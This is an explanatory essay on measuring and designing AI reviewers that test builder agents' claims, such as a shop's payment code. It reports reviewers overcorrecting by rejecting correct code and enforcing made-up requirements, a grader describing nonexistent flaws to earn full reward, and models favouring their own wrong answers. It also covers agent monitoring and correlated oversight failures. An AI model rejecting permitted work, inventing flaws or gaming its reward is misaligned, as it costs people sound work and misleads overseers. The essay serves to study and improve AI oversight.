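Shuffled data are probably an easier test than real false hypotheses. Shuffling breaks the link between two genes that are active in the same tissues, so it removes misleading correlations that could lead POPPER to accept a false hypothesis in practice. In a small comparison on the interleukin-2 task, POPPER's error rate and power were similar to those of nine computational biologists, and it was about ten times faster.

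Even if POPPER kept its error rate at exactly 10%, most of the hypotheses it validates could be false. Suppose it tests 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and validates 60% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. It would validate 30 true hypotheses and 95 false ones, so 76% of its findings would be wrong. Huang and colleagues warn about this problem and suggest methods for controlling the share of false findings, but they didn't test those methods.

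### Which hypothesis is the null?

The word "falsification" can cause confusion. POPPER tries to falsify the null hypothesis, which is the opposite of what the scientist believes, so rejecting it supports the scientist's belief. A reviewer that attacks a builder's claim usually treats the claim itself as the null hypothesis, so rejecting it counts against the claim.

*E-valuator* (2025), a method by Sadhuka and colleagues for monitoring agents, works in this second way. A separate model scores the agent's progress after every step. According to *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), the method compares how probable the scores so far are in unsuccessful runs with how probable they are in successful ones. With an error rate of 5%, it raises an alarm once the scores are 20 times as probable in an unsuccessful run as in a successful one.

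| Method | Null hypothesis | What a rejection means | Error that the threshold limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | The gene has no effect | The scientist's hypothesis is validated | Validating a false hypothesis |
| E-valuator | The agent's run is successful | The method raises an alarm | False alarm |
| Review of the payment claim | The code never charges twice | The claim is refuted | False alarm |

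A developer who reads "error rate below 5%" therefore needs to know which kind of error it refers to. In the payment review, a low rate of false alarms would not protect against misses, because a reviewer that never rejected anything would have no false alarms.

For the same reason, surviving testing does not give a claim the support that POPPER's hypotheses gain when the null hypothesis is rejected. If POPPER reaches its limit with a product of 3, it has not shown that the gene has no effect. Similarly, if the payment code passes every test, the reviewer has only failed to reject the claim, and how much this supports the claim depends on how severe the tests were.

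Sometimes the reviewer can reverse the roles by testing a weaker claim with a number in it. Let the null hypothesis be that at least 1 in 1,000 retries charges the customer twice. If 2,995 randomly chosen retries produce no double charge, the reviewer can reject this null hypothesis at the 5% level, because

0.999^2,995 ≈ 0.05

This supports the claim that double charges affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 retries of the kind sampled, but not the claim that they never happen. It also provides little information about retries after a new login if those are rare in the sample.

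Repeating a check can also give false reassurance. The system for writing mathematical proofs in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) stops revising a proof once it has passed 64 checks by the same model. If each check had an independent 5% chance of catching a flaw, all 64 would miss it only 4% of the time. But if the model couldn't recognise that kind of flaw, all 64 checks would miss it, just as a single check would.

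### What counts as a refutation

A failed test refutes the claim only if both the test and the software used to run it work. In Sion and April's study, a defect in the test software made many sound tests fail on correct code. A refutation therefore needs a witness, meaning a specific case that shows the violation and that someone else can check.

*MAESTRO* (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to prove theorems and verify programs. It writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a small trusted program checks every step. When the system's agents suspect that the statement they are trying to prove is false, the system tries to prove the opposite statement and, in parallel, to construct an example that satisfies every assumption but violates the conclusion. Either one counts as a refutation only if Lean accepts it without any change to the original assumptions.

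A "falsification judge", which is a language model with instructions but no permission to edit files, then makes one of three rulings:

- **Falsified.** Lean has accepted a proof of the exact opposite or a valid counterexample.
- **Overturned.** The proposed counterexample is invalid. This ruling rejects the counterexample, but it doesn't establish that the theorem is true.
- **Inconclusive.** The evidence doesn't justify either of the other rulings.

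The judge has to read the formal statements themselves, because a correct proof can prove something slightly different from its label. The judge may overturn a counterexample with a specific argument in ordinary language, but it may not declare a theorem false without a proof that Lean has checked. The stricter standard makes sense because confirming that a theorem is false ends the run, while overturning a counterexample only sends the agents back to work. An agent's report that it is stuck doesn't count as evidence in either direction.

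Across its benchmarks, Maestro refuted 22 statements. In 16 of them, the error was in the translation into Lean, not in the original mathematics or program. One problem, for example, concerned the value of a function f at 1/2, but the formal version said "f 1/2", which in Lean means f(1) divided by 2. Another statement was wrong in the research paper it came from. It required a structure with eight edges, but its assumptions allowed a well-known structure with only seven. The benchmark's maintainers later removed that problem.

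These cases show that a valid witness refutes the exact statement under review, which may not be what its author meant. If someone had accidentally left the rule about users out of the shop's specification, a reviewer could correctly refute the written claim by having two users pay with the same key. A person would then need to correct the specification, not the code.

Trying to prove a claim can also uncover a counterexample. In one programming task, two models first wrote a standard algorithm that passed all the tests from Maestro's code reviewer. But the algorithm was wrong for networks in which a connection appears twice, because the specification treated these connections differently from the textbook. The agents discovered the mistake when they couldn't complete the proof and one of them found a network for which the algorithm violated the specification. With Claude Opus 5, the system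 then repaired the code and proved it correct.

### Verdict rules for the shop

Most shops won't have a formal proof of their payment code, but they can apply similar rules.

| Verdict | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Refuted | A script starts from a clean database, sends the requests and produces two transactions for one user and key. A separate program runs the script on the sealed version of the code and gets the same result. |
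| Passed | Every planned test ran and met its criteria, and the report names the faults that the tests would probably have caught. |
| Inconclusive | A planned test couldn't run, a failure didn't recur, or the specification doesn't settle whether the result is a violation. The report states which of these happened. |

Faults that depend on timing are harder to reproduce. Suppose two simultaneous retries cause a double charge in 2% of attempts. A single rerun would almost certainly look fine, and it would take 149 reruns to have a 95% chance of seeing the fault again. The reviewer should therefore save the database records from the original failure and report how often it recurred, for example in 3 of 200 attempts. Even one genuine double charge refutes a claim that double charges never happen, and the reruns help to rule out a broken test.

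The release process should not treat "inconclusive" as a pass. Otherwise a builder whose code crashed the test environment could get its work released without a completed test. The process should not record it as a refutation either, because an outage at the payment provider is not a fault in the code. A person can decide whether to repair the environment, clarify the specification or accept the risk.

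### Scoring the reviewer

Verdict rules won't help much if the reviewer gets a better score by ignoring them. This matters most when developers train a reviewer with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more common.

*Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares several rewards for a model that criticises another model's answers to school mathematics problems. The other model then revises its answers.

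| What earns the reward | What the critic learned |
|---|---|
| The revised answer is correct, or better than the original | It was too cautious. It spoiled fewer correct answers but didn't get much better at fixing wrong ones. |
| Mainly turning a wrong answer into a correct one (1 point, compared with 0.2 for keeping a correct one) | It was too aggressive. It fixed more wrong answers but kept spoiling correct ones. |
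| The critic's verdict on the original answer is correct | It got better at judging both correct and wrong answers. |

Rewarding the discovery of faults thus encourages false alarms, and rewarding only the final result encourages the critic to leave things alone. This comparison used one small model, Qwen2.5-3B, so the effects may differ in size for larger models. Xi and colleagues got the best results by first rewarding correct verdicts and then adding a reward for useful feedback. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) likewise found that, for models that build websites, rewarding a critic for both correct judgement and useful feedback worked better than rewarding either alone.

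*ReCrit* (2026) handles the trade-off by scoring four outcomes separately. It gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer, a smaller reward for preserving a correct one, a small penalty for failing to correct a wrong answer, and the largest penalty for making a correct answer wrong.

A reviewer rewarded for correct verdicts can still invent the reasons for them. Shao and colleagues trained a model to grade proofs, giving it the full reward when its score matched an expert's. The model could correctly give a flawed proof a 0, describe a flaw that didn't exist, and still earn the full reward. They then trained a second model to rate whether the reported flaws were real and justified the score, and multiplied the reward by that rating. The average rating of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. Because the second model also produced these ratings,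 they are not an independent measure of the improvement.

For software, running the witness takes fewer resources and is a more reliable check. A developer can remove the reward for invented faults by crediting a refutation only if a separate program reproduces it.

The developer still has to decide how to weigh misses against false alarms. If 90% of claims are true, a reviewer that passes everything will be right 90% of the time, so accuracy alone is a poor measure. One alternative is to give 1 point for a correct verdict, 0 for "inconclusive", −3 for a false alarm and −9 for a miss. Let q be the probability that the claim is true. Then

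expected score for passing = q − 9(1 − q)

expected score for refuting = (1 − q) − 3q

Passing a claim is worthwhile only if q is above 90%, and refuting it only if q is below 25%. Between those values, the best answer is "inconclusive". A reviewer that passes everything would average 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 points, the same as one that always answers "inconclusive", so any reviewer worth using should score above zero. The right penalties depend on how much each error harms the shop. Calculating the score requires claims the developer already knows to be true or false, such as claims about programs with planted faults.

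## How often is a reviewer told to refute right?

A reviewer that rejects every claim never misses a false one, so a low miss rate means little unless the false alarm rate is also known, and vice versa. How much to trust a particular rejection depends on both rates and on the share of claims that were false to begin with.

### One thousand claims

Suppose builders submit 1,000 claims, of which 10% are false. The reviewer catches 80% of the false claims and wrongly rejects 20% of the true ones.

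| | Rejected | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| True claims | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| All claims | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 rejected claims (31%) are false. Of the 740 claims that pass, 20 (2.7%) are false, compared with 10% of all claims before the review. The review helps, but someone has to investigate all 260 rejections to find the 80 false claims.

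In general,

P(claim false | rejected) = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × a)

where b is the share of claims that are false, d is the share of false claims the reviewer catches, and a is the share of true claims it rejects. With the same reviewer, 80% of rejections would be right if half of all claims were false, but only 4% if 1% were. So if builders improve and the reviewer stays the same, more of its rejections will be mistaken.

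People stop reading reports that are nearly always wrong. Agarwal (2026) recounts in *Refute-or-Promote* that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, stopped offering rewards for reported security flaws after AI-generated reports pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%.

When most claims are true, small changes in the false alarm rate affect many claims. In the example, halving that rate to 10% would prevent 90 false alarms, while halving the miss rate to 10% would catch only 10 more false claims. Halving the miss rate is worth more only if a miss harms the shop over nine times as much as a false alarm.

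A small experiment shows that a detection rate can mislead on its own. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, had one model answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems and sent the same answers to three reviewers. The answering model could revise each rejected answer once.

| Reviewer | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers rejected | Correct answers at the end |
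|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52 |
| The same model as the builder | 85% | 35% | 58 |
| A mid-sized model from another developer | 56% | 2% | 64 |
| A weak model | 4% | 0% | 52 |

The reviewer that caught the most errors didn't lead to the most correct answers. Almost half of the original answers were wrong, which raised the share of that reviewer's rejections that were right. If only 10% had been wrong, about one in five of its rejections would have been right, compared with three in four for the model from another developer.

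The builder would have lost more correct answers if it hadn't ignored 15 of the 18 false alarms from its own model. In the other three cases, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one. The experiment was small, so the difference between 58 and 64 could be luck. The software also couldn't read 16% of the reviews from the other developer's model and counted them as passes, which lowered both of that reviewer's rates.

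### Overcorrection in code review

Language models often reject correct code. Jin and Chen (2026) call this tendency overcorrection in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* They took more than 700 small programming tasks from three public benchmarks and paired a correct program for each task with a faulty one. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it.

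The models received three versions of the instructions. The shortest asked only whether the code met the requirement. Another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. These are the results on MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks:

| Model | False alarms, verdict only | False alarms, with explanation | False alarms, with explanation and fix | Misses, verdict only | Misses, with explanation and fix |
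|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.9% | 74.1% | 87.9% | 3.7% | near 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 34.7% | 35.1% | 39.6% | 10.3% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.5% | 55.7% | 62.3% | 6.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.7% | 91.9% | 88.2% | 3.6% | 1.9% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 60.9% | 47.8% | 74.3% | 5.3% | 4.3% |

When asked for an explanation and a fix as well as a verdict, every model raised more false alarms and missed fewer faulty programs than when asked for a verdict alone. The models seem to have rejected programs on less evidence, much as a fingerprint examiner who knows of a confession can declare a match on less similarity. Asking for an explanation without a fix had mixed effects, though it reduced false alarms for Claude and Mistral.

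The trade-off was poor for GPT-4o. The number of faulty programs it missed fell from 19 to almost none, but its false alarms rose from 184 to 451, or about 14 more for each miss avoided. These figures come from equal numbers of correct and faulty programs. If nine in ten programs were correct, there would be about 126 more false alarms for each miss avoided.

Jin and Chen sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false alarms. In 48% of cases, the model claimed that the program's logic was wrong, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it enforced a requirement it had made up. Some explanations contradicted the verdict. GPT-4o's did so 61 times, and in 93% of those cases it rejected a program that its explanation supported.

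These models are now fairly old. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models, some much newer, on 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. Together the models rejected correct modules 325 times and passed faulty ones 59 times, so the imbalance has persisted, though it had almost disappeared in the best models. The last column below applies the formula to a case where 10% of modules are faulty.

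| Reviewer | Misses | False alarms | Rejections that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 13.2% | 46% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 16% |

Someone who looked only at misses would choose Gemini 3.8 Flash, but more than half of its rejections would be mistaken.

### Explain first, then decide

Mahmud's results may also explain why asking for explanations helped so little in Jin and Chen's study. The models there had to give their verdict first, so the explanation could not inform it. Mahmud tested the order separately on three models that had many false alarms. Putting the explanation before the verdict raised accuracy by 8 percentage points on average. Telling the models to trace the logic step by step lowered accuracy by 1 point if the verdict still came first. With both changes, accuracy rose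 by 11 to 16 points, mostly because false alarms fell.

Taking a majority vote over five answers from the same model did not improve accuracy. Mahmud tested this with three models, and all five answers agreed in 93–94% of cases.

Running the code can also remove false alarms. When a model in Jin and Chen's study rejected a program and supplied a fix, their software ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturned the rejection if both versions passed and behaved alike, or if only the original passed. On MBPP, the average false alarm rate across the five models fell from 69% to 29%, and no model's miss rate rose by as much as half a percentage point. These results probably overstate how well the method would work on new code, because the benchmark's own tests come close to being the answer key, and a reviewer of new code has no such tests.

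Models overcorrect in some fields but can be too lenient in others. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, a 2026 audit of models reviewing scientific papers, reports that they overlooked verified errors, gave inflated scores and described figures that nobody had supplied. A developer can't assume that a reviewer will err on the strict side in a new field.

### Refute-or-Promote

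Jin and Chen and Mahmud asked their reviewers a neutral question. Agarwal searched for flaws in security libraries, compilers and technical standards, and instead told agents to disprove each claim that a particular flaw existed. A false alarm therefore meant discarding a real flaw, and a miss meant endorsing one that did not exist, which reverses the usual consequences of these errors.

Candidate flaws went through four stages:

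| Stage | Arguing that the flaw is real | Trying to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A | One agent | Two agents that see only the claim |
| B | Two agents, one with a full summary of the case and one starting fresh | Three agents: one with the full summary, one with only the claim, and one stronger model with a selected summary |
| C | A test on real software, where possible | Agents that challenge how severe the flaw is |
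| D | – | At least one model from another developer, which sees a short summary and where to look in the code |

A candidate passed stage A only if the advocate made a plausible case for it and neither opponent produced a refutation based on the code. The information barrier kept the advocate's reasoning from the opponents during this stage. In stage B, Agarwal deliberately gave the opponents different amounts of context, and considered disagreement from an agent that started fresh more informative than agreement among agents with the full summary.

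Over 31 days, the process rejected about 135 of roughly 171 candidates, or 79%. Two later searches, which used the settled version of the procedure, rejected 25 of 30 candidates. Stage A alone removed about 63% of all candidates.

None of these figures measures accuracy, because nobody checked how many of the rejected candidates were real. Even if all 135 rejections were correct, a reviewer that rejected all 171 candidates without reading them would have been right 79% of the time. There is better evidence for the findings that survived, because four received entries in CVE, the public catalogue of security flaws, and several software projects merged fixes.

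In an early search for flaws in the encryption library OpenSSL, ten dedicated reviewers, including a stronger model acting as arbiter, all agreed that a serious flaw was real. A fresh session then compiled the software and ran three test cases, which showed that the flaw did not exist. All ten reviewers had made the same mistaken assumption, so their votes together were little more evidence than a single vote. Agarwal made testing mandatory after this failure.

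In a colour-management library, the agents unanimously rejected a real flaw because they saw no realistic way for it to cause harm. Another agent, told to search for conditions under which the flaw would matter, found some. The flaw later received a CVE entry. Agents that look only for reasons to reject a claim can evidently find persuasive ones even when the claim is true. Agarwal suggests sending every unanimous rejection to a fresh agent told to confirm the claim, but has not tested this.

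The account comes from one experienced operator looking back on a procedure that changed along the way. Agarwal fitted earlier results to the four stages afterwards and never tested the procedure with one part removed, so we cannot tell how much of the success came from the instruction to refute, the restricted context, the tests on real software or the operator's own judgement.

### A critic for the reviewer

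*Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) adds a critic that challenges the reviewer. A main agent writes the code, the reviewer looks for faults in it, and the critic checks the review for invented faults and for real ones it missed. The reviewer and critic exchange arguments for up to five rounds, during which the code does not change. The main agent then edits the code, and the process starts again.

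They compared this with simpler methods and with MARS, in which three reviewers work separately and a fourth agent combines their reviews. Claude Sonnet 4.5 filled every role.

| Method | 105 programming problems solved | 500 software repairs completed |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 77% | 71.6% |
| One reviewer | 77% | – |
| Two separate reviewers | 75% | – |
| MARS | 82% | 72.6% |
| Reviewer and critic | 87% | 75.2% |

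A single reviewer did not improve results on the programming problems, and neither did adding a second. The reviewer and critic did better, but they solved about five more problems than MARS. Even if they solved every problem MARS solved and five more, a 5–0 split in either direction would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × 0.5^5). On the software repairs, the method used about 4.5 times as many tokens as working without review.

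On a third benchmark, which compares a model's comments on 100 real code changes with those of human reviewers, adding the critic lowered the F1 score from 0.495 for one reviewer alone to 0.457. F1 combines the share of the model's comments that match a human's with the share of the humans' comments that the model finds.

Qiu and Gill attribute this to "false consensus", in which the agents agree without enough evidence. Such agreement can produce both misses and false alarms. In one case, the reviewer approved a faulty change and the critic raised a real problem. The reviewer replied confidently but cited no code, and the critic gave in. In another, the critic accepted all the reviewer's tentative concerns and added one of its own. The model that scored the comments judged three of the five to be fabricated.

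To fix this, Qiu and Gill made the critic choose between agreeing with a finding, citing code that contradicts it, and raising a concern that it can't back with code. If the critic raises such a concern, the reviewer must find code that confirms the fault or drop the finding. The score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested. But Qiu and Gill wrote these instructions after studying failures on this benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new code changes.

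False alarms also damaged correct work. In one of the software repairs, the reviewer objected over a use of the program not mentioned in the task. The critic did not reject the objection, the main agent made extra changes, and the repair failed its tests. The agent working without review had passed the same tests with a smaller change.

### How to measure a reviewer

A developer can measure both error rates by giving the reviewer a mixture of sound programs and programs with planted faults. For the shop, the steps would be:

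1. Collect programs that are correct as far as anyone can establish, with a precise claim about each.
2. Copy some of them and plant one fault in each copy. Keep a fault only if some test passes on the original and fails on the copy.
3. Remove comments, file names and change histories that reveal which programs are faulty, and shuffle the programs.
4. Give the reviewer one program at a time, with its usual instructions and tools. Don't tell it how many are faulty.
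5. Credit a detection only if a separate program runs the reviewer's counterexample and it fails on the faulty copy but not on the original.
6. Count a rejection of a sound program as a false alarm, after confirming that the program really is sound.

The reviewer shouldn't see an original beside its copy, because comparing them is an easier task that never arises in real reviews. Most models in Mahmud's study were better at picking the correct module from a pair than at judging each one separately.

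Running the counterexample matters because a reviewer can reject a faulty program for the wrong reason. GPT-4.1 rejected 59% of correct modules, so it would probably have rejected many faulty ones without noticing the fault. Mahmud had two other models check the explanations for 1,309 correct rejections, and they found that 94% of the explanations identified the actual fault. The weakest reviewer, Llama 3.3 70B, rejected 74% of faulty modules but correctly explained the fault in only 41%.

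A test of reviewers needs sound work as much as faulty work, because a reviewer that rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test with only planted faults. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests whether models can write programs that check an agent's work. Some of these checkers rejected all the work they received, good or bad, and they accounted for 88–96% of each model's false rejections.

Material that is certainly sound can be hard to find. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent scientific papers and tested 12 AI reviewers. They also gave each reviewer a clean copy of every paper. Even a clean copy may contain errors from the original paper, so the researchers had to check whether each objection to one was justified, using calculations where possible and panels of models otherwise.

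The planted errors came in three grades of difficulty. A subtle numerical error might change a decimal, while a blatant one might make percentages add up to more than 100. Grading helps because an overall detection rate depends on how easy the errors are to find. Three leading models given the same one-sentence prompt found 61%, 37% and 12% of the errors in the astrophysics papers. The strongest systems found between 57% and 73% of the subtle errors.

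For most systems, fewer than 10% of the objections to clean papers were clearly false. This differs from a false alarm rate, which would be the share of clean papers that a reviewer wrongly rejects. The share of objections that are false can also rise when a reviewer makes fewer false objections. With a longer prompt, GPT-5.5's false objections to the machine learning papers fell from 12 to 9, but its total objections fell from 131 to 69, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

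### How many planted faults are enough?

Suppose the shop plants 30 faults and the reviewer finds them all. If the reviewer really missed 10% of such faults, it would still get a perfect score with probability

0.9^30 ≈ 0.04

So the result makes a miss rate much above 10% unlikely, but the true rate could easily be 5%. If a reviewer catches all of n independent faults, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is about 3/n. Gemini 3.8 Flash missed none of Mahmud's 114 faulty modules, which puts its upper limit at about 2.6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, the shop would need 299 faults without a miss.

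The range is wider when the reviewer misses some faults. If it misses 3 of 30, the exact 95% interval for its miss rate runs from about 2% to 27%.

The same limits apply to false alarms, where they can matter more. A reviewer that passes all 30 sound programs could still have a false alarm rate of about 10%, or up to 90 false alarms on the 900 true claims in the earlier example. When most claims are true, the shop should therefore test more sound programs than faulty ones.

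Reviewing the same 30 faults ten times doesn't make up for a small set, because the 300 results aren't independent. Zubeldia and colleagues account for a similar problem by treating each paper, rather than each error, as the unit when they calculate margins of uncertainty.

### Do planted faults resemble real ones?

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones. Mahmud tested two faulty versions of 42 chip designs, one with a mistake a model had made and one with a small planted change. The 12 models missed 28 of 504 real faults (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a swapped symbol stands out, while a model's own mistake sits in code written to look right. The false alarm rate was about the same in both tests because they used the same correct versions.

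The reviewer's results in use may not reveal such a difference. Suppose the shop's reviewer catches 80% of planted faults, has a false alarm rate of 20%, and rejects 260 of 1,000 new claims. The shop would conclude that about 100 of the claims were false and that 20 of those had passed. But if the reviewer catches only 60% of real faults, 150 false claims would produce the same number of rejections:

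0.6 × 150 + 0.2 × 850 = 260

In that case, 60 false claims would have passed, three times as many as the shop thought.

Language models can plant more varied faults than fixed rules can. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), which compares the two methods in the cloud software OpenStack, found that a model can use the surrounding code to produce faults that no existing rule covers. But a model can also change several things at once or replace too much of the program. A fault that stops a service from starting is easy to notice, and a reviewer who finds it may still miss a payment service that keeps running with inconsistent records.

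Real faults are scarcer than planted ones and harder to label. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of programs with human and AI errors, uses planted AI errors because its creators couldn't collect enough natural ones with a known origin. Even a failed test doesn't always indicate a real fault. Mahmud found that six supposedly faulty modules were equivalent to the correct versions and had failed only because of quirks in the simulator. They accounted for half of all apparent misses before Mahmud removed them.

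The shop could combine planted faults with its own builder's past mistakes and report a separate detection rate for each. Past mistakes are more realistic, but the shop can include only those that someone noticed.

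## Does a barrier make the reviewer's errors independent of the builder's?

Suppose the builder's tests miss 20% of the faults in the shop's code, and a reviewer behind an information barrier also misses 20%. If their misses are independent, only 4% of faults get past both. The barrier stops the builder from passing its mistakes to the reviewer, but the reviewer can still make the same mistakes on its own.

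### The joint miss rate

Let p be the share of faults that each check misses, and ρ (rho) the correlation between their misses. The correlation is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if both checks miss exactly the same faults. For events that either happen or don't,

ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

and rearranging gives

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With p = 20%, this works out as follows:

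| Correlation | Faults that both checks miss | Second check's miss rate on faults the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 20% |
| 0.2 | 7.2% | 36% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 60% |
| 1 | 20% | 100% |

The last column matters most to the shop because the builder repairs the faults its own tests find, so the reviewer mainly gets the ones those tests missed. At a correlation of 0.5, a reviewer that catches 80% of all faults would catch only 40% of the faults the builder's tests missed.

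### Where correlation comes from

Difficulty alone produces correlation, even between checks that have nothing else in common. Suppose both checks catch every fault in the easy half, and each misses 40% of the hard half. Each still misses 20% overall. If their misses on the hard faults are independent, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of those, or 8% of all faults. That is twice what multiplication predicts, and it corresponds to a correlation of 0.25. In general, if m is the chance that either check misses a particular fault,

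P(both miss) = p² + variance of m

so the more the faults differ in difficulty, the more misses the checks share.

A shared misreading of the specification can let more faults through. Suppose both checks misunderstand a rule in the same way, and 10% of faults break that rule. Both checks miss all of those faults, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. Each again misses 20% overall, but about 11% of faults get past both. More testing might expose the hard faults in the first example, but it wouldn't help here because both checks would take the faulty behaviour for correct.

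Shared training data makes the builder and reviewer more likely to make the same errors. If most tutorials store idempotency keys with the login session, two models trained on those tutorials may both fail to flag code that does the same, even if neither has read anything the other wrote.

A barrier removes none of these causes, and they are hard to tell apart. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated judge. It lists overly literal reading, unstated conventions and shared training among the possible reasons, but says its data cannot separate them.

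*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) treats all shared causes of error as one hidden factor, so it doesn't address the question. Each model gets a score that combines this factor with independent random noise, and it makes an error when the score falls below a threshold. A correlation of 0.5 between these scores implies fewer shared misses than a correlation of 0.5 between the misses themselves. If two checks each miss 20% of cases, both miss the same case about 9% of the time when the correlation is between scores, and 12% when it is between misses. A claim that two models have "correlated errors" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which was measured.

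### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, which Chen and Avizienis proposed in the 1970s. Several people or teams each write a program from the same specification, and the system combines the outputs so that correct versions can outvote a faulty one. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

Knight and Leveson tested in 1986 whether programs written separately fail independently. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) describes how 27 programmers at two universities each wrote a program from the same specification for a missile-interception system, without communicating with one another. Several programs still failed on the same input significantly more often than they would have if their failures were independent. A follow-up study traced most of the shared failures to a few kinds of fault.

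Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and in 1990 Knight and Leveson published a reply accusing them of misrepresenting it. Bishop pointed to ambiguities and omissions in specifications as a source of shared failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) also attributes shared failures to common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning. Littlewood and Miller argued that using deliberately different development methods could help reduce them. Hatton showed that several versions can be worth having even when their failures are not independent.

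The formula supports Hatton's point. At a correlation of 0.5, adding the second check still cuts the missed faults from 20% to 12%. The experiment undermines the claim that they will fall to 4%, but it doesn't show that a second check is useless. Errors may be more correlated in AI review, because two sessions of the same model differ far less than the experiment's 27 people did.

### Fresh sessions of the same model

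Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, tested how far a barrier helps when builder and reviewer are the same model. Six small open models answered questions about medical images, such as where a finding was or what disease it indicated. They collected 20,394 wrong answers and had every model judge all of them. The models judged each answer in a fresh context, with the same instructions and no mention of which model had written it.

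All six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. The statistical analysis accounted for the possibilities that a model accepts nearly everything or that its mistakes would convince any model.

Suppose a model would accept another model's wrong answer to a question 60% of the time. The odds of acceptance are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. An odds ratio of 2.32 raises those odds to about 3.5, or a 78% chance of acceptance, and a ratio of 8.53 raises them to about 12.8, or 93%.

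A further test, with equal numbers of right and wrong answers, examined whether the models simply preferred their own answers regardless of correctness. They favoured their own in both cases, but on average the preference was 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers (95% interval 2 to 12). The test was too small to establish this difference for any single model. Jin and colleagues did not identify the cause. The models may have missed the same errors when reviewing as they did when answering, or they may have responded to a familiar style of answer.

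Hiding the answer as well as its author didn't make the reviewer's errors independent of the builder's. In a sample of 1,503 wrong answers, the researchers gave the same model the image and question again without the earlier answer. It got only 125 right, and in about three quarters of cases the new answer repeated or fitted the old mistake. When they used such a second attempt to check the first, it accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers across the five sets of questions. Models that saw the answer and judged it directly accepted 68% to 76%, so working through the problem again behind a strict barrier caught fewer wrong answers than an ordinary review.

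A more specific test, called MirageCheck, worked better. The model turns the disagreement between the original answer and a second attempt into one neutral question, such as which side of the image a finding is on. A fresh session sees only the image and that question, and records what it observes. Another session then decides which of the two unlabelled answers the observation supports. This reduced the acceptance of wrong answers to 40% on average, compared with 59% for the best alternative tested. Every session used the same model, so a well-chosen test can make up for some of the missing independence.

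The procedure was still not a good reviewer. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of right answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers it rejected) was 61%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that a fresh context and hidden authorship do not make a model's errors as a reviewer independent of its errors as a builder. The study had no reviews from the original session for comparison, so a fresh context may still help. Image questions may also be an unusually hard case, because the models couldn't run anything and relied on the same visual perception for both the answer and the review. A reviewer of payment code can send requests and count the resulting transactions. Its blind spots can still affect which requests it tries, but not how many transactions those requests produce.

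A model's agreement with itself is weak evidence that it is right. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something that met a criterion and then to judge whether it did. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. This is only an association across ten models, but it is a reason not to choose a reviewer for its consistency.

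### Do different models make different mistakes?

A reviewer may still share the builder's errors even if it is a different model. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one set of 71 models and about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

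After allowing for accuracy and other features, two models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than two models from different developers. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even when their developers and designs differed.

A reviewer that works out its own answer and compares it with the builder's will pass any mistake they share. When Kim and colleagues used models as judges in this way, the judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves.

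A fair measure of similarity has to allow for accuracy, since two good models will agree often just because both are right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency:

k = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here "agreement" means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models with 90% accuracy would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of questions. If two models with that accuracy agree on 91%, k is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82) = 0.5. Goel and colleagues refine this by counting two different wrong answers as disagreement and using the probability that each model gives to every option.

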